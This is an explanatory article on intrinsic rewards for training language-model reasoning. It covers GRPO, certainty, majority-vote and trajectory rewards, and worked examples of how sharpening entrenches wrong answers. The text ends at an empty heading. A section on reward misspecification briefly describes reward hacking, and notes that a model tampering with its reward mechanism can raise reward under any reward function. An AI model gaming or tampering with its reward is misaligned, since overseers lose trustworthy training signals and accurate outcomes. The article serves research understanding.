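# How self-generated rewards can reinforce spurious correlations in language-model reasoning

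## What does it mean for a model to reward its own reasoning?

An intrinsic reward is a training signal that a program computes from a language model's own outputs or internal states, without an answer key or other outside check. Since 2025, many research groups have used such rewards to train models to reason about mathematics, code and science. The model attempts a question several times, and the program scores each attempt by some property of the output, such as how confident the model was or how well the attempt agrees with the others. Training then makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. This helps as long as the property correlates with sound reasoning, but when it doesn't, training reinforces whatever errors and shortcuts score well.

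### Tokens, chains and repeated attempts

Given a question and the response so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The computer draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the response and repeats until the response ends. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

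A chain of reasoning is a response that puts the working before the answer. For 17 × 24, a model may write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the total is 408. Since the model draws each token at random, on a second attempt it may write 58 instead of 68 and end at 398.

Repeated attempts show which answers the model tends towards. With access to the token probabilities, we can also measure how concentrated they are. The distribution is peaked if one token has a probability of 0.99, and flat if a hundred tokens have 0.01 each. "Confidence" in this field usually means a statistic of this sort, which need not match what the model writes about how sure it is.

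### Raising the probability of rewarded attempts

Reinforcement learning trains a model using rewards. The model is called a policy, which means a rule for choosing actions. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) treats each token as an action. In the simplest setup it describes, the model receives a single reward for the whole response at the end.

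For each sampled response, the update rule shifts the model's parameters in the direction that raises the logarithm of that response's probability, scaled by the advantage. The advantage measures how much better the response did than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the response more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that the source of the reward and the design of this rule have separate roles. The rule computes the update in the same way whether the reward is good or bad.

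Many intrinsic-reward methods use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older PPO algorithm usually estimates its baseline with a second network about as large as the model. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to one question and uses their mean reward as the baseline. The advantage of each response is its reward minus this mean, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

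Suppose a model attempts 17 × 24 four times and answers 408 once and 398 three times. Graded against an answer key, 408 gets a reward of 1 and 398 gets 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong attempt gets about −0.58. All the tokens in a response share its advantage, so the update reinforces every step of the correct response, including any that are clumsy or irrelevant.

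The advantage depends entirely on comparison within the group. If all four attempts earn the same reward, each reward equals the mean and the question contributes nothing to the update. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this is why GRPO runs often draw far more samples per question than older methods. It also notes that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving extra weight to questions on which the attempts vary little. If two of the four attempts were right, each correct one would receive only +1.

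GRPO limits each update by clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction in one step. A separate penalty limits how far the trained model moves from the starting model overall. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the trained model gives an outcome probability p and the starting model gives it q, the divergence is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all outcomes, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Training maximises the reward minus β times the divergence, where β is a small constant.

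The penalty's effect depends on its coefficient, β, which Zhao, Kang and colleagues set to 0.005 in the main experiments of *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025). Suppose the starting model splits evenly between two possible answers to a question, and training raises the probability of one to 90%. The divergence over the answers is about 0.37, so the penalty is about 0.002. If the favoured answer earns a reward of 1, the expected reward rises by 0.4. The full penalty is larger in practice because it also counts changes of wording in the chain, but the same small β scales those down too. Some methods loosen the penalty further. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) periodically replaces the reference model with the latest version of the trained one. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) leaves the penalty out for simplicity and to save memory, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also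 omits it. Even when it is kept in full, the penalty applies equally to correct and mistaken changes.

### Answer keys, and why they run short

The standard method for training language models to reason is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Its reward is external, meaning it depends on something outside the model. *RL-ARC* (2026) gives the simplest form, in which the reward is 1 if the model's answer equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the reward comes from running the program against a set of tests.

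Intrinsic training can keep GRPO's sampling, group comparison and penalty, and change only the reward. Zhao and colleagues replaced the answer-key reward with a measure of the model's confidence. Other groups use a majority vote, which gives a reward of 1 to the attempts that reach the most common final answer. Zhao and colleagues use the term "internal feedback" for this approach, while He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, use "unsupervised RLVR" and call the part of it that relies on the model alone "intrinsic".

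Models are trained to reward their own reasoning because reference answers are expensive. Mathematics needs solutions from experts, and code needs thorough test suites and somewhere to run them. Companies often hold large private archives with many questions but few labels. Many useful tasks have several acceptable answers, and Yang and colleagues add that human review gets more expensive as chains of reasoning grow longer. Once models match or pass human specialists, reliable reference answers will be difficult to obtain at any price, according to He and colleagues.

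Besides using human labels, a developer can get external evidence by hiding the next words of an existing text and rewarding the model for predicting them, or by asking a separate model to act as judge. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes the tradeoff: "No reward is both reference-free and trustworthy." Answer checkers need a reference answer, while judges tend to be overconfident and trained models can learn to exploit them. Intrinsic rewards avoid the expense of these methods but lack their independent evidence.

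### From entropy minimisation to reasoning models

The idea is older than today's language models. In 2004, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, Grandvalet and Bengio studied classifiers that had a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. They added a term to the training objective that lowers the entropy of the predictions on the unlabelled examples. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely. The added term pushes the boundary between classes away from regions where examples crowd together, which is useful if the classes form separate clusters.

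Grandvalet and Bengio stated that unlabelled data help only under an assumption like this. In their first simulations, the average error rate fell from 14.9% to 14.1%, compared with 10.4% for a classifier with every label. They also tested the method on data whose clusters were unrelated to the labels. It did no harm there because cross-validation, which checks against the labelled examples, set the weight of the entropy term close to zero. Training on intrinsic rewards alone can't use this check because it has no labelled examples.

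In *Pseudo-Label*, Lee (2013) trained a network on unlabelled images by treating the class it currently favoured for each image as the true label, and updated these labels each time the network's weights changed. With 600 labelled handwritten digits, the pseudo-labels cut the test error from 8.57% to 5.03%. Lee argued that the procedure amounts to entropy minimisation, and warned that too much weight on the pseudo-labels disturbs learning even on the labelled data.

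Test-time adaptation went further by updating a trained model, without labels, on the same inputs it had to classify. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) reward a language model for low entropy in its responses, and they name Tent, a test-time adaptation method, as the most relevant forerunner of their own. They compare the model to someone taking an exam without outside help who reworks an answer until sure of it, and they acknowledge that confidence doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

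Several groups published similar methods in 2025, some based on confidence and others on agreement. Early results were good. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on competition mathematics and tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 problems. Its score rose from 54.4% to 61.2% with the confidence reward, and to 63.6% with either the majority vote or the answer key.

The word "intrinsic" can mislead readers who know older reinforcement learning, where it usually meant a bonus for novelty. An agent earned reward for reaching situations it predicted badly, so that it would explore. Prabhudesai and colleagues note that exploration methods mostly raise entropy, whereas theirs lowers it. The older sense survives in work on exploration such as *CIG* (2026), and a few methods for reasoning mix the two. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) combines a curiosity bonus with a trajectory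 reward, which depends on how the model's leaning towards an answer changes over its reasoning steps. Training on the bonus alone did not help a small Llama model, which scored 46.2% on MATH500 afterwards, compared with 47.0% without training.

### Ways for a reward to go wrong

A reward is mis-specified when the behaviour that scores highest differs from the behaviour its designers want. A call centre that pays staff for each call they close will get short calls, whether or not the callers' problems are solved. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) studies simulations with deliberately mis-specified rewards. In one, the goal was short commutes but the reward was traffic speed, and training on that reward made commutes longer.

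A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the right answer that holds in some data but is not a reason for the answer. A pupil who notices that the longest option in a multiple-choice test is usually correct, and answers on that basis, is using a shortcut. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) describes a medical model in which asthma appeared to protect patients because doctors had treated high-risk asthmatics more aggressively.

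*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) lists mis-specified rewards and spurious correlations as separate causes of misaligned goals, since spurious correlations can misalign a model's goals even when the reward is correct. With intrinsic rewards, the two causes overlap because the model is rewarded for its confidence, which accompanies correct answers in some data but not in others.

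Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gave a 70% chance of rain. One common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer gets a penalty of 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.36 at 60%. *RL-ARC* describes how adding this penalty to an answer-key reward makes the highest total reward depend on both accuracy and suitable confidence. A certainty reward lacks this correction because it rewards confidence whether the answer is right or wrong.

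The last term, reasoning norm, means a standard by which people in a field judge whether someone reached a conclusion properly, beyond whether it is correct. A pupil who cancels the sixes in 16/64 gets the right answer, 1/4, but no teacher would accept the method. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* observes that answer keys, too, can reward a faulty chain of reasoning that reaches the correct answer by coincidence.

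Researchers often call such failures reward hacking, meaning that the model's behaviour exploits a gap between what is rewarded and what people wanted. Mis-specification describes the designers' mistake in leaving that gap. When a call-centre worker hangs up early to earn a bonus, for example, the worker is gaming the bonus and the manager has designed it badly. Although "reward hacking" sounds like misconduct, neither term implies that the model intends anything, since the update rule just raises the probability of whatever scored well. Reward hacking can also happen without mis-specification. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that tampering with the mechanism that delivers a reward can increase the reward under any reward function, including one that describes the goal perfectly.

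### One model, two jobs

The central worry about intrinsic rewards is that the model grades its own mistakes. Take the four attempts at 17 × 24 again, with 408 once and 398 three times, and replace the answer key with a majority vote. The three wrong attempts now get a reward of 1 and the correct one gets 0. The advantages change sign, to +0.58 for each wrong chain and −1.73 for the right one, so training makes the error more common and increases its majority in the next vote. Confidence rewards can fail in the same way, and *DE-Venus* (2026) warns that an overconfident model may reinforce its own errors. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that the reward is nearly accurate for confident correct answers and far off for confident mistakes. An independent grader would also make errors, but they would be less likely to match the model's. The loop also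 strengthens right answers wherever the model already favours them, which helps to explain the early gains. The question of when training without labels works "remains unsettled" (*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, 2026).

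## What exactly do these rewards measure?

Intrinsic rewards come in four families. Certainty rewards measure how concentrated the model's token probabilities are, and agreement rewards measure how many attempts reach the same answer. Trajectory rewards track how strongly the model leans towards an answer from one reasoning step to the next. Some researchers have also proposed rewards that use the network's internal activations. A wrong answer can score well in any of the four families, but a mistake that scores well in one may score poorly in another.

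### Certainty, token by token

Intuitor, the method of Zhao and colleagues, compares the model's token probabilities at each position in a response with a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely. The reward is the average KL divergence between the two over all positions in the response, which Zhao and colleagues call self-certainty. At a single position it is:

KL(U‖p) = −(1/V) × Σ log(V × p_j)

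Here U is the uniform distribution, V is the vocabulary size, p_j is the probability of token j, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary.

RENT, a method by Prabhudesai and colleagues, instead uses the negative of the average token entropy as its reward. One version of another method, EM-RL, uses the same formula.

Lowering entropy and raising self-certainty both reward peaked distributions, and He and colleagues describe them as functionally similar, but the two measures weight tokens differently. Entropy weights each token by its probability, so it mostly reflects the tokens the model might write. Self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the most probable token has only one hundred-thousandth of the weight, so the score mostly reflects how improbable the other tokens are.

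A four-token vocabulary is enough to show the difference. Suppose that at one position the model strongly favours one token, with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. At another position, two tokens are equally likely and the other two are very unlikely, with probabilities of 0.4999, 0.4999, 0.0001 and 0.0001.

| Measure | Clear favourite | Two-way tie |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 2.08 | 3.57 |
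| Negative entropy | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| Probability of the top token | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Gap between the top two tokens | 0.96 | 0 |

The tie gets the higher self-certainty, although the model is equally likely to choose either token. Every other measure in the table gives the better score to the position with a clear favourite. Self-certainty can still be informative in practice. On MATH500, Zhao and colleagues found that a model's correct responses tended to have higher self-certainty than its incorrect ones, and that training with Intuitor made the separation clearer. They chose the measure partly because earlier work had found it less biased towards long responses than entropy.

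Averaging entropy over a whole response can hide uncertainty at the step that determines the answer. Suppose a model working out 17 × 24 assigns equal probability to 68 and 58 for 17 × 4, and the random draw gives 58. The entropy at that token is about 0.69 nats, but in a response of 100 tokens it adds only 0.007 to the average. The model then adds 58 to 340 with near certainty, so the average entropy of the wrong response is almost as low as that of a confident, correct one.

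Prabhudesai and colleagues found that confidence correlated best with accuracy over the last few tokens of a response, especially those of the final answer, and hardly at all over the early ones. Their reward formula nevertheless averages confidence over every token.

### Whole responses and answer tokens

A method called RLSC uses the probability of the entire response as its reward. This probability is the product of the token probabilities, so the reward strongly favours short responses. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give a product of 0.36, while 200 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each give 0.13, even though the model was more certain of every token in the longer response.

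A second version of EM-RL uses the average log-probability per token as the reward. This removes the bias towards short responses, but it lets the model raise its reward by padding a response with predictable tokens. If 100 tokens have an average log-probability of −0.20, adding 100 tokens at −0.01 raises the average to −0.105.

Zhao and colleagues tried both approaches. When they rewarded the logarithm of the whole product, Qwen2.5-3B's responses quickly became shorter and its accuracy dropped sharply. When they rewarded the average, the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B produced longer and longer responses until training became unstable.

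*Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (van Niekerk, Vukovic et al., 2025) measures certainty only in the model's final answer. For each token of the answer, its method, RLSF, subtracts the probability of the second most likely token from that of the most likely one, then averages these gaps to get a confidence score. Van Niekerk and colleagues consider the gap more reliable than a token's probability alone because that probability does not show whether another token was almost as likely.

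RLSF uses this score as a reward only indirectly. The model first produces ten candidate responses to each question by starting from each of its ten most likely first tokens and then always choosing the most likely next token. A program ranks the candidates by their gaps. RLSF then trains a separate reward model on these rankings, and that model scores responses during reinforcement learning.

The small model Phi-2 improved from 54.5% to 61.1% accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Its calibration error, the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy, fell from 25.1 to 19.6 percentage points. Van Niekerk and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that RLSF improves calibration on every task without harming accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Gemma 2's calibration error rose from 12.2 to 12.5 points. A Qwen model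 lost 1.4 points of accuracy on another arithmetic test.

They also give an example of a confident mistake. A question asks what people gain from all the thinking they do when they study a new subject, and the expected answer is knowledge. Before training, the model chose "fatigue" with a probability of 0.993, so the gap to its second choice was at least 0.986 out of a maximum of 1. After training, it still chose fatigue, but with a probability of 0.712.

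### First results with certainty rewards

Zhao and colleagues trained their models on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and compared Intuitor with a version of GRPO that used an answer key. Besides mathematics, they tested code writing (LiveCodeBench), predicting the output of short programs (CRUXEval-O) and a broad multiple-choice exam (MMLU-Pro). Scores below are percentages.

| Model | Test | Before training | Intuitor | Answer key |
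|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | 67.3 | 79.2 | 82.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | LiveCodeBench | 9.3 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | CRUXEval-O | 23.6 | 41.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU-Pro | 37.7 | 37.9 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 63.6 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LiveCodeBench | 2.6 | 19.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MATH500 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | LiveCodeBench | 22.0 | 30.0 | 29.6 |
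| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH | 43.6 | 47.6 | 49.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | MATH | 30.2 | 37.2 | 37.4 |

In mathematics, training with the confidence reward works nearly as well as training with the answer key, and sometimes as well or better. Llama models also improve, though less than Qwen models.

Training only on mathematics with Intuitor made the 3B model better at writing programs, but training with the answer key did not. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to Intuitor's reward, which covers the whole response and not just its final answer. But the advantage disappears in the 7B model and almost disappears in the 14B model. It also depends on β, the coefficient of the KL penalty. The 3B model scored 15.3% on LiveCodeBench with β at 0.005, but 9.0% with β at 0.0001 and 8.1% with β at zero, both slightly below its score before training.

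RENT also produced large gains. Prabhudesai and colleagues report that it raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH500, and from 11.0% to 27.0% on the 2024 AIME, a harder set of 30 problems from a competition for strong high-school students. In the same comparison, Intuitor reached 20.0% on AIME and a majority vote reached 17.2%, about three problems fewer than RENT.

A reward that only checked whether the answer was in the required format raised the AIME score to 15.6%, so part of the gain did not require a measure of confidence. Except on GSM8K, the researchers trained the model on the same questions they tested it on, though without the answers. This suits their aim of adapting a model to a given set of questions, but the gains are weaker evidence that the model would do better on new ones.

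### Agreement between attempts

TTRL, short for test-time reinforcement learning, uses the majority-vote reward. The most common answer wins even if it has less than half the votes.

The program must extract an answer from each response and decide whether two answers match, which is easy for a number but difficult for an essay. EMPO instead groups responses by meaning and rewards each response with the fraction of all responses that belong to its group. If five of eight responses agree, each of the five earns 0.625, and a response that agrees with no other earns 0.125. This method can reward free-text answers, provided there is a dependable way to judge whether two texts mean the same thing.

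Certainty and agreement are closely related mathematically. If the reward for a response is its own probability, as in RLSC, the expected reward is the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible responses. This is the chance that two independent attempts match word for word. With many samples, EMPO's expected reward is the chance that two attempts mean the same thing. Agreement is therefore certainty about the answer, regardless of the wording. Thousands of different chains can end in 408, and the probability of that answer is the sum of their probabilities, which can be high even if each chain is very unlikely. RENT and Intuitor score one chain at a time, so their rewards don't measure this total.

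This is why the two kinds of reward can score the same answer differently. Suppose a model attempts 17 × 24 six times. The correct answer is 408, and the fourth attempt is confident but wrong. The table shows an invented average entropy for each attempt and the advantages that GRPO would compute from three rewards.

| Attempt | Answer | Average entropy | Advantage: negative entropy | Advantage: majority vote | Advantage: EMPO |
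|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 408 | 0.30 | +0.52 | +1.00 | +0.89 |
| 2 | 408 | 0.35 | +0.21 | +1.00 | +0.89 |
| 3 | 408 | 0.50 | −0.73 | +1.00 | +0.89 |
| 4 | 398 | 0.10 | +1.77 | −1.00 | −0.45 |
| 5 | 398 | 0.45 | −0.42 | −1.00 | −0.45 |
| 6 | 418 | 0.60 | −1.36 | −1.00 | −1.79 |

The majority vote gives the same advantages as an answer key would. The certainty reward gives the largest advantage to the confident mistake and makes the correct third attempt less likely. EMPO ranks the answers by vote count, so it penalises 418 more than 398, though both are wrong.

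A vote can also be the riskier choice. If we swap 408 and 398 throughout the table, the vote reinforces three wrong attempts, while the certainty reward gives its largest advantage to a correct one. Which reward does better on a question depends on whether the model's wrong answers are common, or uncommon but confident.

### CoVo: following the path to an answer

A majority vote gives the same reward to a chain that heads towards 408 from the start and one that wavers until the last line. CoVo, the trajectory reward in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, is meant to distinguish them by measuring consistency and volatility, the two properties it is named after.

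The program first samples several responses to a question and lists the different final answers. It then divides each response into steps, for instance at line breaks. State 0 is the question alone, state 1 is the question plus the first step, and so on. For each state s and each answer y on the list, the program computes a distance:

d(s, y) = −(1/|y|) × Σ log π(y_j | s, y_1 … y_{j−1})

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, and π is the probability the model gives each of them if it has to answer immediately after state s. The more probable the answer, the shorter the distance. For a one-token answer, a probability of 0.8 gives a distance of 0.22, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. The model only computes probabilities for existing text, which is much faster than generating new text. The paper estimates that this takes about 4.5 seconds per response for a 7B model.

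Consistency is the share of states at which the response's own final answer is the closest on the list. Volatility is the position of the last state at which another answer is closer, divided by the total number of states.

Suppose two responses have ten states each, numbered 0 to 9. In the first, another answer is closer than the response's own only at states 0 and 1, so its consistency is 0.8 and its volatility is 0.1. In the second, another answer is closer at states 4 and 9. Its consistency is also 0.8, but its volatility is 0.9 because another answer was still closer at state 9, just before the model answered. State 0 comes before any reasoning, so a response scores higher if the model already favoured its answer at that point.

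The paper measured both properties on four benchmarks and found large differences between correct and incorrect responses. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, average consistency was 0.818 for correct responses and 0.236 for incorrect ones. Average volatility was 0.310 for correct responses and 0.822 for incorrect ones.

These averages combine responses to many questions, which may exaggerate how useful the properties are. A model tends to waver more on hard questions, which it also gets wrong more often, and that alone would produce a gap between correct and incorrect responses. To be useful as a reward, consistency must separate right from wrong answers to the same question. The paper's training curves are more direct evidence that it does, since CoVo's reward accuracy stayed high and was steadier than the majority vote's.

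### From two measurements to one reward

CoVo gives the same trajectory reward to all responses that share a final answer. The simplest way to compute it would be to subtract volatility from consistency for each response and average the results. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* describes this as too sensitive to outliers and combines the responses as vectors instead.

The program treats each response as an arrow whose length is the response's consistency C and whose angle in radians is its volatility V, so its coordinates are C × cos V and C × sin V. It adds the arrows for a given answer and divides the length of the sum by the number of responses. The arrows partly cancel unless they all point the same way.

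The last part of the reward is a curiosity bonus, which is larger when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens in the next reasoning step. This encourages varied reasoning. To keep a few extremely improbable tokens from dominating the bonus, the method subtracts ln(K + 1), where K measures how far the token distribution is from uniform.

With this combined reward, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 68.2% on MATH500, up from 63.6% before training. Majority-vote training reached 67.8%, EMPO reached 67.4%, and GRPO with an answer key also reached 67.4%. CoVo uses the Reinforce++ update rule instead of GRPO, and Reinforce++ with an answer key reached 67.6%.

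CoVo beat the majority vote by two of the 500 problems (0.4 points) and GRPO by four (0.8 points). The standard error of a score near 68% on a test of this size is about two points. Training without labels kept up with training on labels in this experiment, but the differences are too small to establish which method is best.

### Does CoVo penalise volatility?

Under the aggregation formula, a response that is alone in reaching its answer earns a trajectory reward equal to its consistency, whatever its volatility, because an arrow's length doesn't depend on its angle. The same is true if several responses share an answer and have equal volatility, since all their arrows point the same way.

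Two responses that share an answer and each have a consistency of 0.8 get a reward of 0.8 if both have a volatility of 0.1, and the same reward if both have a volatility of 0.9. If one has a volatility of 0.1 and the other 0.9, the arrows partly cancel and the reward is 0.8 × cos(0.4), or about 0.74. A pair that wavered until the end therefore gets the same reward as a pair that settled early, and a mixed pair gets less. Subtracting volatility from consistency would have given 0.7 to the early pair, 0.3 to the mixed pair and −0.1 to the late pair, which is the order that follows from the paper's reasoning.

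So the published formula penalises differences in volatility among responses with the same answer, not volatility itself. For example, if two responses with the same answer both have a volatility of 0.9, lowering one to 0.1 reduces the reward.

This appears to contradict Appendix B of the paper, which gives a proof that the reward falls as volatility rises. In the proof, the volatility of one response, V_i, changes by Δv while the others stay fixed. The effect on the reward then depends on the sine of V_i − V_j + Δv/2 for each other response j, and an increase in volatility lowers the reward if these sines are positive. The paper argues that they are positive because a change that moves a response away from its group tends to be large.

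That argument assumes that the response's volatility rises above the rest of its group. Raising the lower volatility in the mixed pair from 0.1 to 0.9 makes the expression 0.1 − 0.9 + 0.4 = −0.4. Its sine is negative, and the reward rises from 0.74 to 0.8. The proof therefore holds when a response becomes less stable than the rest of its group, but fails when a more stable response becomes as unstable as the others.

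The formula also limits how much volatility can affect the reward. Volatility lies between 0 and 1, so the directions of any two arrows differ by at most one radian, or about 57 degrees. CoVo's trajectory reward is therefore the group's average consistency, reduced by at most about 12% when volatility varies within the group.

This makes it harder to credit volatility for the benchmark results, but it doesn't undermine the results themselves, because consistency alone showed a large gap between correct and incorrect responses. In the paper's ablation tests, which remove or replace parts of a method to see what each contributes, the vector formula usually did better than simple subtraction in mathematics. Without the curiosity bonus, the Qwen model scored 68.0% on MATH500 with the vector formula and 66.4% with subtraction. On MMLU-Pro, subtraction did better in every comparison, by 0.2 to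 0.7 points. None of the tests used consistency alone, which would have shown whether volatility adds anything.

### Signals from inside the network

The rewards so far use token probabilities or finished answers. A model also produces hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (Furuya and Tanimura, 2026) investigates whether hidden states change differently when a model reasons its way to a correct answer.

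Their score, StALT, combines two distances. One is how far a layer's hidden state moves between consecutive tokens. The other is how far the hidden state moves between consecutive layers at the same token. At each token, the method uses the distances between layers to set weights that add up to 1, with the most weight on layers that change the hidden state most. It then takes the weighted average of the movement between tokens, and averages that over the response:

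StALT = average over tokens t of Σ W(t, l) × ‖h(t, l) − h(t−1, l)‖

Here h(t, l) is the hidden state of layer l at token t, and W(t, l) is the layer's weight. The score is higher when hidden states change more from one token to the next in the layers that are most active at that point. Computing it requires no labels or training.

To test StALT, Furuya and Tanimura measured the probability that it would score a randomly chosen correct response higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the reasoning model Qwen3-4B, StALT reached 0.84 on GSM8K and 0.69 on MATH500. Simply scoring shorter responses higher did about as well, at 0.83 and 0.71. StALT still had some predictive value among responses of similar length, so it isn't just a measure of length. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, StALT was close to useless, at 0.54 and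 0.56.

The difference in StALT between correct and incorrect responses also varied by subject. It was largest in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, and much smaller in history and law. Furuya and Tanimura suggest that StALT reflects sustained computation and is a weaker signal when a question mainly requires recalling facts. If so, a reward of this kind would carry little information about which answers are right in knowledge-heavy fields.

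Furuya and Tanimura mention label-free reinforcement learning as a possible use of the StALT score, but they did not train a model on it. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on worked solutions to a set of problems. Its accuracy on those problems rose slightly while its StALT score fell steadily, which they interpret as a shift from reasoning towards memorised patterns. Whatever the cause, rewarding high StALT scores would have worked against a change that made the answers more accurate.

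### The assumption they share

All of these rewards rely on the assumption that the measured property tracks correctness. He et al. state this assumption for certainty rewards, which require higher confidence to go with correct answers, and for agreement rewards, which require greater consistency across samples to do so. Van Niekerk et al. start from a well-calibrated model, although they also report gains with a poorly calibrated one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* proves that CoVo can improve true accuracy in bounded time, but the proof assumes that incorrect responses are rarely rewarded as correct.

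The assumption is most plausible when the model already knows the subject fairly well. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that Intuitor depends on this knowledge. When they applied it to the base version of Llama3.2-3B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, accuracy on MATH began near zero and stayed there. They think this was probably because the model was unfamiliar with the chat format.

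Even in a capable model, a property can track correctness across a whole benchmark and fail on particular questions.

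## Why does the training strengthen mistakes as well as correct answers?

Intrinsic rewards make a model's most likely answers even more likely, an effect researchers call sharpening. The calculation is the same whether those answers are right or wrong. He et al. derive sharpening for the majority-vote reward by following a single question through repeated rounds of training. They use this to explain how the same process can both raise average accuracy and make particular errors permanent.

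### One round of training

Suppose a program has counted the votes on a question and fixed the rewards at 1 for the majority answer and 0 for the rest. Training looks for the policy π that maximises the expected reward minus the KL penalty:

E[r(y)] − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

Here y is a response drawn from π, r(y) is its reward, and π_ref is the reference model. The best possible policy has an exact formula:

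π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. We can check the formula by using it to rewrite the objective as β log Z − β × KL(π‖π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so no other policy scores as high.

For the majority-vote reward, the factor e^(r(y)/β) is e^(1/β) if a response gives the majority answer and 1 if it doesn't. If the majority answer starts with a total probability of p, its new probability is:

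p' = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, p/(1 − p). Each full round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether or not that answer is correct. The quality of the reasoning doesn't matter either, because every chain that ends in the majority answer gains by the same factor.

He and colleagues then hold a new vote and use the updated model as the reference for the next round, so the gains compound. If the original model remained the reference and the same answer won every vote, the best policy would be the same in every round, and the majority answer's probability would stay at p'.

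### A wrong answer with a narrow lead

Suppose β = 1, so that each full round multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72. The model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.40, the right answer with probability 0.35, and other wrong answers the rest of the time.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading wrong answer | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Right answer | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
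| Other wrong answers | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The expected reward rises from 0.40 to 0.93 while accuracy falls from 0.35 to 0.04. The wrong answer's lead of five percentage points is enough, because the reward doesn't depend on the margin of the vote. If the right answer had started at 0.40 instead, it would have reached 0.93 by the same arithmetic.

Real runs use a much smaller β. At Zhao and colleagues' value of 0.005, one full round would multiply the odds by e^200, an 87-digit number, and make the model practically certain. But real training takes only a small step towards the optimum before the next vote, so how fast the odds grow depends more on the size of those steps than on the penalty.

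### Where accuracy ends up

Before training, a model's accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the right answer. If sharpening runs to its limit, that probability becomes 1 on questions where the right answer was initially the most likely one, and 0 on all others. Average accuracy therefore ends at the share of questions where the model's most likely answer was right before training.

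Suppose a model faces ten questions. On six of them, the right answer is the most likely, with a probability of 0.50. On the other four, a wrong answer is the most likely, with a probability of 0.40, and the right answer has a probability of 0.35. Average accuracy starts at (6 × 0.50 + 4 × 0.35) / 10, or 44%. If training makes the model always give its most likely answer, accuracy rises to 60%. A benchmark would show a gain of 16 points, but the model would now always fail the last four questions. Before training, eight attempts at one of those four had a 97% chance of including at least one right answer.

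How often the majority answer is right depends partly on how many answers the votes are split among. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if only two answers are possible, the right one needs a probability above one half to be expected to lead the vote. A right answer can lead with a probability far below one half if the wrong votes are split among many answers.

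Sharpening also damages calibration, even in a model that starts out perfectly calibrated. For example, a model might give its favoured answer a probability of 0.60 on every question in a set of two-answer questions, and that answer might be right 60% of the time. A single sampled answer is then right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). After full sharpening, the model is right 60% of the time but 100% confident. The Brier score of its favoured answers, for which lower is better, rises from 0.24 to 0.40.

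### Does the probability really reach 1?

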